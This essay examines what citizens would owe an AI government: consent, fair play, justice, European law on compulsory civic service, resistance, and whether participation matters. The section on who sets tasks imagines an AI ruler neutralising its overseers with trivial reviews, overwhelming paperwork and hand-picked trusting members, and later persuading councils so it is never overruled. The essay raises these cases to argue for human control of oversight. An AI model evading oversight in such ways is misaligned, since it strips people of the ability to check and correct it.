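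If an AI governed the whole world, people couldn't refuse consent by leaving. If officials had drifted into signing whatever an AI proposed, voters would at most have consented to the officials, not to the AI, just as parents who hire a babysitter haven't agreed to let her send her cousin. An elected AI president would have a better claim to obedience, since some philosophers count taking part in elections as consent.

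An AI could also properly ask everyone for their consent to be governed, which no government has had the staff to do. Harry Beran proposed that states invite each member to accept or refuse an obligation to obey. Those who refused could leave, secede with others or live in a territory set aside for dissenters. An AI could explain the terms to each person and answer their questions for as long as they liked. Critics of Beran doubt that an agreement is voluntary if the alternative is to give up one's home, and it would be even less voluntary if a very persuasive AI explained the terms with the aim of getting people to agree.

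In *AI and the Social Contract*, Chung and Schiff test AI governance against explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, and his objection applies even if well-informed people might agree to be ruled by an AI that decided better than anyone else. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient on the grounds that the patient would have agreed after reading the medical literature.

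Civic duties don't require a human ruler. New citizens in many countries swear loyalty to a constitution. Someone who promised to obey an AI could owe obedience to the other people who had made the same promise, whether or not breaking it could wrong the AI itself.

### Fair play when machines do the work

H. L. A. Hart argued that when people restrict their own liberty under common rules, they have a right to the same restraint from those who benefit. John Rawls later called this the duty of fair play. A man who jumps a ticket barrier treats the paying passengers unfairly, even if the train would have run without his fare. He owes the fare to them as much as to the railway, so he would still owe it if a computer drove the train.

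Robert Nozick thought the principle of fair play let people impose obligations on others by doing them favours. He imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and assign each adult a day to run it. He argued that a woman who has sometimes enjoyed the broadcasts doesn't have to give up her day, because she never agreed to take part. Simmons adds that receiving a benefit is different from accepting it, and nobody can turn down national defence. George Klosko, the leading defender of fair play, replies that people can owe a share even for benefits they didn't choose, as long as the benefits are worth the effort, almost everyone needs them, and the scheme distributes its benefits and burdens fairly.

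An AI government could easily provide benefits that everyone needs, but its citizens might not share the burden of providing them. Suppose AI systems plan the budget, staff the hospitals and guard the borders, and taxes on AI companies pay for it all. A citizen who contributes nothing isn't taking advantage of her neighbours, because they haven't contributed anything either. Simmons thinks that people in democracies already tend to see public services as something they buy from a central authority with their taxes, not as the result of other citizens' cooperation, and under this AI government they wouldn't even be paying for them.

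If the AIs had welfare of their own, they might be the ones making the sacrifice, and people who lived off their work might owe them something in return. This would probably be decent treatment or a share of resources, since the AIs would have little use for human service such as jury duty. If they had no welfare, their work would involve no sacrifice for people to make up for.

Obeying the law would still be a burden even if AIs did all the work. If watering lawns is banned during a drought, a man who waters his at night takes advantage of neighbours who let theirs die, whoever made the rule. Fair play could therefore support a duty to obey, at least where the law requires people to restrain themselves.

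But an AI government might not need people to show much restraint, because it could shut off their garden taps or build cars that can't exceed the speed limit. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls this pre-emptive governance in *Lecture I* (2024). He argues that since a fully algorithmic government could in principle do without obedience, the right to govern can't correspond to a duty to obey, only to a duty not to resist or interfere. The driver of such a car wouldn't have to obey the speed limit, but she would have a duty not to disable the device that enforces it. This may not differ much from a duty to obey, since a law against disabling the device would be one more law to obey. Still, a duty not to interfere requires very little of people and gives them no reason to sit on a panel.

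### Burdens that the ruler can't carry

One reply to the difficulty about shared sacrifice is that an AI can collect taxes and run hospitals for people, but it can't check its own power for them, any more than a treasurer can audit her own accounts. Some people would have to give up time to examine its decisions, and perhaps take risks by refusing its requests. Everyone would benefit from these checks, so those who never took a turn would be free riders.

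This seems right, but a governing AI's inability to check itself doesn't show that people have to do all the checking. AIs from other companies could do most of it, as long as people could stop those AIs too. The rest might take a few hundred people at a time, so each person's fair share would be a small chance of being called up and a duty to come if called.

The work must also do some good. A panel that can't stop anything fails Klosko's first condition, because its meetings have no effect and so aren't worth anyone's effort, however many people attend. If useless work could create a duty, Nozick's neighbours could set up a watch committee with no powers and claim that everybody on the street owed it a day of their time.

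A duty to set up the first panel to check the AI would also need some basis other than fair play. Hart's principle protects people who are already doing their part, so if nobody is watching the AI yet, a person who stays at home isn't taking advantage of anyone.

### Justice and membership

Rawls's natural duty of justice could be a basis for what people owe under an AI government. It requires people to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them, and to help create just arrangements where none exist, if doing so isn't too great a burden. People have this duty even if they never agreed to it, and they owe it to other people generally.

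Under Rawls's formula, whether the ruler is a machine doesn't matter in itself, provided that its institutions are just. Later versions are stricter. Anna Stilz, for example, argues that law binds people only if it gives them equal rights, considers their interests equally and allows everyone it coerces a voice in making it. An unelected AI could meet the first two conditions perfectly and still fail because nobody had a voice in making its laws.

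Simmons objects that a duty to support just institutions doesn't explain why a person should support those of her own country, when another country's might be better or need more help. A single AI government for the world would remove this problem. If copies of the same AI governed France and Switzerland separately, the problem would be at its worst, because a resident of Lyon would have no obvious reason to prefer the French copy. But Jeremy Waldron's answer would still work. People who live close together have to deal with one another constantly, so they need common rules, and the people of Lyon mostly deal with others in France.

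Dworkin bases the duty on membership instead. He compares political community to family and friendship, which carry obligations that people often haven't chosen. He thinks this holds only in a community committed to treating all members with equal concern and respect. Members owe these obligations to one another, so they can remain even when the ruler is an outsider. George I came to the British throne from Hanover and spoke little English, but his subjects could still have obligations to one another.

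An AI could change the relation between members, though. If it looked after everyone equally and people no longer had to do anything for one another, they might become like guests in a hotel, who owe each other little beyond not disturbing one another. Samuel Scheffler describes the duty of members as doing their share, as the group's own norms define it. If the AI wrote all the norms, those norms would hardly be the group's own. A human dictator would cause the same problem, and an AI that people elected and could replace might avoid it.

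Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, combines fairness, the natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good, because each may justify different parts of what a state does. Simmons doubts that combining several unsatisfactory principles produces a good one. Combining them still seems useful here, because obeying an AI's laws and serving on its panels are different demands. *Political Obligations of Obedience and of Participation* notes that everyone subject to a legal order can have a duty to obey it, even people who have no part in making the law. A Canadian who lives in Portugal has to follow Portuguese law, but few people would expect her to help run the country. If an AI government made all the laws itself, every citizen would be in her position.

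Most of the arguments therefore give people some reason to obey a just AI government, and they owe this obedience mainly to one another. The woman who won a place in the lottery is probably wrong to say that she owes nothing, if the panel can really stop a deployment and other people are taking their turns.

### What a state may compel

A moral duty to serve doesn't automatically entitle a state to compel service. Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits forced or compulsory labour. As a starting point, the European Court of Human Rights defines this as work demanded under threat of a penalty from someone who hasn't volunteered for it. Jury service fits that description, but the article exempts four kinds of work: work in detention, military service or its civilian substitute, service in an emergency, and "normal civic obligations". Stoyanova (2025) regards this list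 as exhaustive, so a European state that wanted to compel people to oversee an AI would have to fit the work into one of those categories.

The exception for normal civic obligations is the most promising. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Zarb Adami v. Malta* (2006), a pharmacist had been on the Maltese jury lists since 1971 and had been summoned for three trials. When he failed to appear for another in 1997, a court fined him 100 liri, about €240. He complained that jury service fell almost entirely on men. In 1996, 174 men and 5 women had served, although the law treated both sexes alike. The judges accepted that jury service was a normal civic obligation, but said that normal work can become abnormal if the people who must do it are chosen in a discriminatory way. They found by six votes to one that Malta had discriminated against him, but he did not get the fine back.

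The one dissenter, Judge Casadevall, thought that if civic obligations fall outside Article 4's ban on forced labour, the rule against discrimination can't apply to them under that article. Judge Garlicki, who voted with the majority, read Article 4 more broadly, as governing the duties that states may impose. His reading would suit an AI government better, because judges could examine how a state chose people for a new duty as well as whether the duty was on the article's list of exemptions.

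A 2025 guide from the registry of the European Court of Human Rights lists other obligations that European judges have accepted, including fire service, emergency duty for doctors and employers' duty to deduct taxes from wages. In cases about lawyers and doctors, judges have considered whether the state paid for the work, whether the duty rested on social solidarity and whether the burden was disproportionate. A paid week on an oversight panel chosen by fair lottery would probably be accepted too, because it closely resembles jury service.

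Compulsory voting is easier to defend because it takes so little time and is hardly labour. Australia fines people who don't vote, but the ballot is secret, so nobody can stop them from leaving it blank. People could do the same if votes on an AI's plans were compulsory, so a state could make them turn up without getting them to think about the plans.

National service would be much harder to justify than jury service. The exemption for military service covers civilian work only as a substitute for conscription, so it might not help a state whose armed AIs had replaced its conscripts. That state would have to argue that a year of civilian work was a normal civic obligation, though jury service usually takes far less time. If the purpose was to give young people something to do, it would also be hard to justify penalizing those who found something else to do.

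### Requiring work that may be unneeded

The German state of Baden-Württemberg required men, but not women, to serve in the fire brigade or pay a levy. Enough people volunteered that no man had to serve in practice, so the levy became the only real duty. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights found this discriminatory in *Karlheinz Schmidt v. Germany*. An AI government could similarly keep many civic duties whose main effect was to make people pay fines.

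The best argument for compulsion is that volunteers may be unrepresentative. A volunteer panel would probably attract AI enthusiasts, committed opponents and people with a lot of free time. Compulsion could bring in people who are too tired after work to volunteer or who have never thought about the subject, and it would spread the burden more evenly. It may also be impossible to know in advance whether the work is needed. A town that has had no fires for ten years might still want a fire brigade, but people who had lived comfortably under an AI for ten years might be slow to volunteer for a panel that seemed pointless.

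If service is compulsory, people who attend only to avoid a fine may approve whatever is in front of them. Compulsion also gives the ruler a new way to punish people. And if the task has no effect, the state is taking days of someone's life for show. Someone who spends those days approving hospital plans that their decision can't change has a stronger complaint than a conscript who peels potatoes, because the conscript's work helps feed the army.

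Before compelling anyone to serve on a panel, it seems reasonable to require the state to show that leaving the panel empty would matter in a year when the AI made a serious mistake. This is probably true of the panel that can block armed machines, so short compulsory terms seem fair. Volunteers would do for a panel that only writes comments, since leaving it empty probably wouldn't matter. There should also be an exemption like the one for conscientious objectors. A person who thinks the AI has no right to rule might refuse to serve on its panels but agree to help people bring complaints against it.

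### Who would set the tasks?

An AI ruler with the power to set civic duties would decide what its own overseers work on. It could make an oversight panel ineffective without abolishing it, by asking members to review library opening hours while it reorganised the police, sending them 4,000 pages with too little time to read them, or calling up the most trusting people whenever an important review was due.

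An AI government might also do harm without intending to. In Malta, officials drew jurors' names by lot every month, but from lists compiled by the police commissioner, two magistrates and the court registrar. In 1996 those lists contained 4,298 men and only 147 women, though no law required the compilers to prefer men. People who were listed tended to stay listed, as one pharmacist did for 34 years. An honest AI could produce a similar imbalance by following a sensible rule, such as calling people whose absence would cause the least disruption.

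People outside the AI's control should therefore decide who serves, what they examine and when they meet. An elected legislature could do this, or a constitution could fix a minimum that the AI couldn't reduce. Panel members should be drawn by lot from the whole electoral register, perhaps with numbered balls in a draw that anyone can watch. The drawback is that people may choose the wrong cases to examine, because the AI would usually know better where mistakes were likely. It could suggest cases, as long as the panel was free to ignore the suggestions and ask about something the AI considered trivial.

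If the AI could overrule all of this, compulsory service would be much harder to justify, because people would face penalties for refusing to take part in an inspection of the AI that the AI itself had designed.

### Resisting an AI government

Refusing to serve is a mild form of resistance, and under a bad enough government people might have a duty to go further. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* that the usual grounds for obeying the law also require people to resist injustice, according to Northeastern University's summary of the book. If fairness requires people to do their share in a fair scheme, it can also require them to stop supporting one that exploits others. A duty to rescue could mean hiding a family that the AI had wrongly ordered to leave the country. Membership in a political community could mean standing up for citizens whom the government treats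 as inferior. People would owe resistance, like obedience, mainly to one another.

But a government can lack legitimacy without being especially unjust. Suppose an AI that nobody authorised has gradually taken over a country's decisions and governs rather well. Simmons thinks a state's illegitimacy removes the strong presumption in favour of obeying it, but doesn't by itself create a strong duty to oppose it. That seems sensible. People under such an AI might have no duty to sabotage the tax system, but still have a duty to demand a vote on the AI's rule and to refuse to help make it permanent.

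How people resist matters more when a machine runs essential services. Martin Luther thought that Christians must disobey commands that conflicted with God's but must not actively resist their rulers. Under an AI that didn't need obedience, such disobedience might accomplish nothing, while an attack on a data centre could stop the ventilators in a hospital. Delmas defends leaks, some computer attacks and even some violence, but thinks resisters should generally choose the least harmful action that could work. For most people under an AI government, this would mean publishing what they knew, refusing to cooperate and helping victims.

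Resisters can also be wrong. Delmas recognises that people who are certain of their cause can be dangerous, and she recommends being vigilant against propaganda and self-deception and willing to change one's mind. Both would be difficult if most of what people knew about the government came from the AI. Resisters might fail to notice a serious injustice, or believe a rumour and attack a government that had done nothing wrong.

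Lazar would have people act much earlier. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024) he argues that AI systems at all like existing ones very probably couldn't govern legitimately, even if they were aligned with human interests. He concludes that people should prevent the deployment of all-powerful AI systems, and that researchers who expect to entrust government to such systems have compelling reasons to change direction. Someone who thinks voters could authorise an AI may find this too strong. But he seems right about the timing, because nobody can have a duty to do what has become impossible, and resistance works best while the government still needs people. An official who has been signing hospital closures unread can refuse to sign any more and tell parliament why, but she may lose the chance to refuse once closures no longer need a signature.

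## Why take part if AI would decide better alone?

An official who refuses to sign a hospital closure protects patients if the closure is a mistake. But if the AI is usually right when they disagree, her refusals will do patients more harm than good.

The same goes for juries, elections and citizens' assemblies. If an AI decides better alone than with any human help, then any change people make to a decision will usually be for the worse, and if they change nothing, they have wasted their time. Someone who cares about her neighbours should apparently stay at home. People may improve some of an AI's decisions, depending on the task. But it is worth assuming here that they don't, because the best-known defenders of taking part cared at least as much about what it does to people as about the decisions.

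### Brennan's case for staying at home

Jason Brennan, an American political philosopher, used similar reasoning about human voters. In *Polluting the Polls* (2009) he argues that everyone has a right to vote, but that people who would vote badly ought not to. Nobody has to become a surgeon, but anyone who does should be competent, and he thinks the same of voters. His evidence that many voters are not competent comes largely from the economist Bryan Caplan, who compared the opinions of economists with those of the public. For example, most economists oppose using price controls to fight inflation, while most other people support it. Brennan asks what voters should do if they are as bad as Caplan believes, without trying to settle whether they are.

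One bad vote does very little damage, which makes it hard to see why anyone has a duty not to cast it. The expected value of a vote is the chance that it decides the election, multiplied by the difference between the candidates. In Brennan's example, the better candidate would add $33 billion to the American economy, about 122 million people vote, and each has a 50.5% chance of preferring her. By the formula he borrows, a vote for her is worth a fraction of a dollar with more than 2,600 zeros after the decimal point, so driving to the polling station does far more expected harm than casting a bad vote.

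This almost certainly understates what a vote is worth, because the formula assumes someone knows exactly how voters lean. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. With $33 billion at stake, a good vote would then be worth about $550 to the country, and a bad one would do fairly serious harm.

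Brennan doesn't need the larger number, because he thinks people shouldn't join in a collectively harmful activity when they would give up little by staying out. He defends this partly by appealing to fairness. A person who pollutes as he pleases takes advantage of others who restrain themselves to keep the air clean, and bad voters similarly enjoy voting for whatever makes them feel good while everybody lives with the policies. Bad voters can serve the common good in other ways, such as by working or adding to the country's culture. He doubts that it is morally better to think clearly about economics than to be a firefighter with the usual misconceptions about it.

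If an AI decided better than anyone, nearly everyone would be a bad voter by comparison. Brennan requires only that voters be justified in thinking their choice promotes the common good, not that they be right, according to a review of his later book *The Ethics of Voting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. But the best-justified opinion about hospitals, for example, might be the AI's. A voter who adopted that opinion would vote well but add nothing to the decision. To justify rejecting it, she would need some reason to think she had noticed something the AI had missed.

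*Depoliticising the Polls*, González-Ricoy's reply to Brennan, argues that people in a democracy inevitably disagree about morality, so there is no sound definition of a bad vote. That seems right about assisted dying and less so about price controls. The argument also limits the objection that people needn't take part because an AI would decide better alone. It is clear what "decide better" means when the question is which bridge will collapse, but much less clear when the question is whether to spend the money on the bridge or on a hospice.

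The other ways of serving that Brennan suggests might not be available either. An AI that could run a country could probably also put out its fires and staff its hospitals, so a citizen who took his advice to contribute by working might not find a job. However, people without jobs would have more time. Brennan complains that hours spent learning economics can't be spent learning the violin, but someone without a job might have time for both.

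He wants everyone to keep the vote, which he calls a "badge of equality", and he rejects voting exams because the party in power would abuse them. Equal votes are also a kind of insurance, because if informed voters started to exploit everyone else, the others could start voting again. Under an AI government, this insurance works only if votes still have some effect and people who have left everything to the AI for forty years can tell when to stop.

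### Mill's good despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill attacks the common saying that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Such a ruler would have to be all-seeing and supervise every branch of the administration in a twenty-four-hour day. An AI running as thousands of copies would not have this difficulty. Mill then supposes that the despot overcomes it, and says the result would be a ruler of "superhuman mental activity" and a passive people.

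Mill thinks the people would decay. Hardly anyone thinks hard about a subject if the thinking can have no effect, so most people would know about public affairs only as someone knows about a trade without ever having used its tools. They would also care less about others, because a person with nothing to do for his country "will not care for it". Mill even considers a good despot more harmful than a bad one in an advanced country, since comfort weakens people's will to resist. In his view, the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

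Mill's evidence for this is poor. He relies on prejudices about the character of whole nations, such as that "Orientals" are the most envious people in the world. People also did a lot of serious thinking about politics under absolute rulers. Kant wrote about republics and perpetual peace as a subject of the king of Prussia. Mill could call him an exception, but Kant had many readers who had no vote either. Mill expected a passive people to be conquered by a stronger neighbour, but an AI government with good defences could presumably prevent that.

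In another respect, Mill's worry is more serious under an AI than under a king. A king's subjects still had to run their own farms, shops and households, and Mill thought this kept up some practical ability. If AIs did that work too, people would lose the practice.

Mill also considers a despot who holds his power in reserve and mostly lets people govern themselves, with a free press, local self-government and even elected councils. Mill concedes that this would prevent much of the decay. But people who can form their own opinions will sometimes disagree with the ruler. If he gives way to them, he is really a constitutional king; otherwise he has to suppress them or face a long struggle that Mill thinks he would lose.

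An AI could also persuade people to agree with it. It might do this so well that it never had to overrule the councils. Their members could then deliberate for years without finding out whether it would have let them decide against it.

Mill accepts a temporary dictator who uses his power to remove obstacles to freedom. Chiu and Taylor, in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot*, explain that the enlightened despot whom Mill sometimes endorses must cultivate the virtues people need for democracy. An AI might teach these virtues very well. But Mill's despot can give up power once people govern themselves tolerably well, whereas an AI would never give up power if people first had to govern as well as it does.

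### Does taking part teach people anything?

Mill's remedy for passivity was to give ordinary people public duties. In the chapter *That the Ideally Best Form of Government Is Representative Government*, he describes juries and parish offices as a school of public spirit, where a shopkeeper has to weigh interests other than his own. He thinks participation is useful "even in the smallest public function".

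Alexis de Tocqueville had made a similar claim a generation earlier, after travelling around the United States. In *Trial by Jury Considered As A Political Institution*, part of *Democracy in America*, he calls the jury a "gratuitous public school ever open", which teaches jurors to exercise their rights and makes them less selfish. He considers this the jury's greatest advantage. He says he doesn't know whether juries are useful to the people whose cases they decide, but he is certain that they are good for the jurors.

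If an AI judge would convict fewer innocent people than a jury does, keeping juries in order to educate jurors would send more innocent people to prison, which would be hard to justify to a defendant. It would be more reasonable to let people practise on decisions where mistakes do little harm, provided that taking part teaches them something.

The best-known test of this uses court and voting records. Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, collected the names of 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and matched 65% of them with their voting histories, typically for about five years before the trial and five years after. They compared jurors who deliberated with jurors whose trials ended early, for instance because the parties settled. The comparison is sensible because jurors usually don't cause a trial to end early.

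Among jurors who had voted in fewer than half of the elections open to them, those who deliberated on a criminal jury later had higher turnout than the comparison group. The difference was about 4 percentage points for juries that reached a verdict and about 7 for hung juries, which deliberated for nine hours on average instead of less than four. There was no significant change among frequent voters, jurors in civil cases, or alternates, who sit through the trial but don't join the deliberation. *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller, 2014) mentions a seven-state study in which civic engagement also rose after criminal trials but not, overall, after civil ones.

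This evidence is decent but not very strong. Gastil and colleagues had to use counties with accessible records, and they left out people who had always or never voted. The effect appeared in only one of the four groups they analysed, and the result for juries that reached a verdict passed only a lenient statistical test. Voting more often also doesn't necessarily mean judging better. Brennan might regard the finding as bad news, because jury service mostly brought out people who had been staying away from the polls.

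Spain drafts people by lottery to run polling stations for a day, which provides a cleaner test of a smaller duty. Those who don't turn up can be fined or even imprisoned. *Compulsory civic duty and turnout* (Artes and Jurado, 2023) surveyed 279 officers drafted for a day in April 2019 and 1,319 other people. The officers were about 8% more likely to report voting a month later, but the difference had disappeared by November. The effect occurred mainly among those who already thought voting was important, and the officers' answers to eleven questions about voting and democracy had not changed. Serving seems to have reminded them of a duty they already believed in without teaching them much.

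James Fishkin and colleagues reported a longer-lasting effect in a 2024 article about America in One Room, a 2019 event where more than 500 registered voters discussed national issues for a weekend. About a year later, their voting behaviour differed from that of a control group, and the researchers attribute this to greater political engagement. But the event was a deliberative poll, which is much shorter than most citizens' assemblies and doesn't ask its members to agree on recommendations.

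Deliberating about something serious seems to affect some people, and merely turning up seems to have less effect. But the jurors in these studies all believed that their verdict would count, and nobody compared them with jurors who knew that it wouldn't. The closest comparison is with hung juries, which showed the largest effect even though they reached no verdict. Even so, what happened to the defendant depended on whether they agreed.

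### Taking part for its own sake

Civic humanists, whose tradition goes back to Aristotle, regard taking part in public life as part of a good life, even if it teaches nobody anything. Brennan replies, with John Rawls, that politics doesn't need to matter as much to people today as it did to the male citizens of Athens. He values democracy partly because it makes people safe enough to ignore politics. Each view could be right about different people. If so, an AI government should let people take part without expecting everyone to want to.

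But people govern themselves only if their decisions take effect. If an AI ignored the votes of a town meeting, the townspeople would only be holding a discussion, which isn't what civic humanists value. If the AI obeyed the votes, the town would get worse decisions. That might be acceptable if the result were a park with badly placed benches, and people who choose their own careers often suffer worse results. It would not be acceptable if the result were a water supply that poisoned children, who had no vote. Taking part for its own sake therefore seems most defensible where mistakes are tolerable and fall mainly on those who make them.

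Equality is a better reason to have the right to vote than to use it. Brennan compares that right to a badge of equal status, and people who stay at home have the badge too. An AI that took away everybody's vote wouldn't rank one citizen above another. But if a few officials or company employees could still influence the AI, everyone else would have good reason to demand a share of that influence, even if they would use it badly.

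### Make-work in utopia

If people need something public to do, a benevolent AI government could provide it even if it didn't need their help. The novelist Iain M. Banks imagined something like this in his Culture novels, where trillions of people live in great comfort alongside Minds, AIs far more capable than they are. Machines could do all the work, but Banks explains in *A few notes on The Culture* that people hate to feel exploited and "also hate to feel useless". So where a factory needs intelligent supervision, the Culture can adjust the amount to suit the number of people who want to supervise.

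Its politics gives people about as much to do. Anyone can propose a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. Machines usually carry out the result, while humans take turns serving, mostly as liaison officers. Starships' Minds don't need a crew, and Banks puts the status of the humans aboard somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites". Even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. People who want a more serious purpose can find it in Contact, which tries to help less fortunate civilisations, though most of them feel useful through its work without doing any of it.

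Banks admired the society he invented, but not every reader does. *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia* (Boris the Brave, 2025) deliberately reads the books against their obvious meaning and sees the humans as a manipulated population. It points out that most of the novels are told from the viewpoint of Culture members, who accept the Culture's ideology.

Giving people unnecessary work would be manipulative mainly because of the pretense that it was needed. It does no wrong to a factory supervisor who knows that the machines could manage without her and enjoys the work anyway, just as people at a gym aren't wronged by lifting weights that don't need moving. But if she thinks the factory depends on her, someone has deceived her, and she will probably stop feeling useful when she finds out.

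An AI government could avoid the deception by telling people when a task is practice. A fire drill is useful even though everybody knows there is no fire. A town could ask some residents to draw up a budget without AI once a year, if people might one day need to know how. The exercise would become make-work if the government told them they were setting the real budget.

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objects that the Culture's humans are no longer the main characters in their own story, because the Minds do everything important. Giving the humans more tasks wouldn't answer this objection. He asks whether people who already had long lives, good health and room to grow would want to create superintelligences alongside them. He would rather have a powerful AI that isn't a person and doesn't replace humans as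 the main characters.

Taking a turn as a liaison officer wouldn't give anyone much influence over the world's future, but few people have ever had that. The citizens of Luxembourg have very little, and this doesn't seem to ruin their lives, perhaps because they still run their own country. If that's the reason, an AI government would do better to leave people some affairs of their own than to consult them about everything.

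John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), welcomes the end of most paid work but worries that machines will cut the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. His preferred remedy is a life built largely around games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, could carry the ball to the hole but uses a club. Danaher thinks games can give people skill, friendship and achievement even if the results don't matter to anyone else. Many people would enjoy politics as a game, and a mock parliament with real rivalries could be a very good one, but nobody would owe it to their fellow citizens to play.

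Nick Bostrom goes further in *Deep Utopia* (2024), imagining a world in which technology can do everything better than people, including much of what they now do in their free time. Nobody would need to exercise to stay fit, and a robot might even be a better parent. People could still enjoy themselves and set themselves artificial goals. But Bostrom thinks some purposes might survive without anyone having to invent them, because they depend on a particular person or community doing something. For example, a machine can't keep someone's promise for them, and a family that wants to honour its dead may have to do so itself.

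### Work that needs a person

Some public work might survive for the same reason. The objection that people make decisions worse doesn't count against work that is valuable because of who does it.

Care is the most familiar example. A robot might lift a dying man more gently than his daughter could, but he might still want her in the room. Sitting with him is a family duty, but this kind of care becomes a civic duty when people look after one another as members of the same community, for instance by visiting prisoners or old people who have no family. Human care matters more to some people than to others. Many patients would rather have a machine wash them than a stranger, and an unwelcome visitor does no good.

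Bearing witness means paying attention to what happens to someone and being ready to tell others about it. In England and Wales, volunteers on independent monitoring boards can enter a prison and talk to any prisoner. Cameras and an AI could make a more complete record than the volunteers, but a prisoner may want another person to know what has happened to him. From 1996, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission let victims of apartheid-era abuses describe in public what they had suffered. Few of them saw anyone go to prison for the abuses, but many wanted the country to acknowledge what had happened, and a machine's transcript could not have given them that acknowledgement.

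People whom an AI government had wrongly deported might also want the citizens in whose name it acted to listen to them. Listening would be a full civic role, because it concerns what a political community has done to one of its members. The hearings would be only for show if the government held them to avoid bringing anyone back.

Mediation avoids the objection in a different way, because a mediator doesn't decide anything and so can't impose a worse decision than an AI would make. Norway's public mediation service uses lay people to help settle quarrels between neighbours and some criminal cases, many involving young offenders. An AI might propose a fairer compromise, and neighbours who preferred the AI could ask for it instead. Some probably would, since an AI is less likely to gossip, but others might find it easier to apologise in front of someone from the next street. Keeping neighbours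 out of court helps the whole community, whereas settling a contract dispute between two companies is mostly a private service.

Local associations differ in whether they are civic and whether they need people. A choir needs people to sing in it, but singing isn't a civic duty. In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), Robert Putnam found that Italian regions with more choirs and sports clubs had better governments, though it's hard to tell which caused which. A tenants' association is more clearly civic if it represents residents to whoever runs their buildings. The objection that AI would decide better alone doesn't apply to some of its decisions. If forty tenants have to choose between a bicycle shed and a vegetable garden, the better choice is mostly the one they want, and the AI would have to ask them to find out. The objection does apply to a volunteer lifeboat crew. If drones could reach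 drowning people faster, the volunteers should stay ashore, however much the town enjoys having a crew.

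## Can people set the aims that AI rulers pursue?

A country's citizens might choose its aims, such as longer lives or cleaner rivers, and leave AI to find the means. Thomas Christiano proposed a version of this without AI in *The Rule of the Many* (1996), in which politicians and officials work out how to achieve the basic aims that citizens choose. Sætra's defence of AI technocracy also depends on people keeping control of society's fundamental goals.

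Choosing an AI ruler's aims would give people a job that they aren't obviously worse at than the AI. An AI may know more about hospital finance than any voter, but *Democracy on Mars 3* points out that even people who know little about policy know a lot about their own lives, needs and desires. The job would be useful as long as the public's choices affected policy.

### What counts as a shorter wait?

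Suppose a country of a million people tells its AI to shorten ambulance waits. 900,000 of them live in cities and 100,000 in the countryside, and everyone is equally likely to need an ambulance. The AI can afford one of two plans:

| Plan | Wait in cities | Wait in the countryside | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| More city crews | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 10.2 minutes |
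| More rural crews | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 11 minutes |

If the AI minimises the average wait, it will hire city crews. But a voter who meant that nobody should wait half an hour for an ambulance would want rural crews. The AI could follow the instruction to shorten waits with either plan, so it has to decide how much saving a farmer ten minutes matters compared with saving nine people in a city two minutes each. It would also have to decide whether a man with chest pains should always go before an old woman who has been lying on the floor for hours with a broken hip.

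The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought this was normal. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that officials choose their values and policies together rather than ranking their values first, because people often learn how much they care about something only when they see what they would have to give up for it. Most city voters have probably never thought about rural ambulances, so they may have no opinion for the AI to discover.

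General aims can also hide disagreement. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first had AI agents represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AIs. The agents agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest round the rules allowed. To get real disagreement, the researchers had to make the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities.

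Voters could give more precise instructions, for instance that nobody should wait more than 25 minutes. But if they keep adding rules, they will end up writing the policy themselves, and they will need to know what they give up with each rule. It seems better for the AI to draw up several plans, work out which disagreements about values most affect the choice between them, and ask people about those. The AI would still have to judge which questions are about values. If it thought the average was obviously the right way to measure waits, it might never ask people about that.

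### Interviews and surveys

Isaac Asimov took the idea of asking people to an extreme in "Franchise" (1955). A computer called Multivac chooses one American, a shop clerk named Norman Muller, as the only voter in the 2008 election. It asks his opinion on things like the price of eggs, but not whom he wants as president. It also measures his physical reactions, then combines the results with everything else it knows to work out who would have won an ordinary election. Muller is proud of his part afterward. His answers may well affect the result, but he doesn't know how, so he couldn't have used them to help a candidate he liked.

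A real AI government could interview everyone about its draft plans and revise them in response. The hard part would be inferring people's values from their reactions. A man who dislikes the plan for rural crews might not care about farmers, or he might care about them but doubt the forecast. Even if the AI understood each person perfectly, it would still have to find something that people with different values could accept.

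AI companies have tried small versions of this to decide how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic used the statements with broad support to train a model, an approach it called Collective Constitutional AI. The model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own rules, and was about as good at language and mathematics.

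Two years later OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes in response to some of the disagreements. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts the agreement at 80%. In a follow-up in January 2026, OpenAI asked people to rate possible criteria for judging an AI's answers, from 10 (the AI should definitely do this) to minus 10 (it should definitely avoid this). People could also add their own criteria, but other participants didn't see them. If the company had overlooked something that mattered to most participants, the ratings wouldn't have shown how many shared the concern.

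In all of these cases the company designed the exercise and decided what to do with the results, which is reasonable for a company that wants advice about a product. But a government AI that surveyed people on the same terms would only be consulting them. People would set its aims only if it had to act on their answers.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

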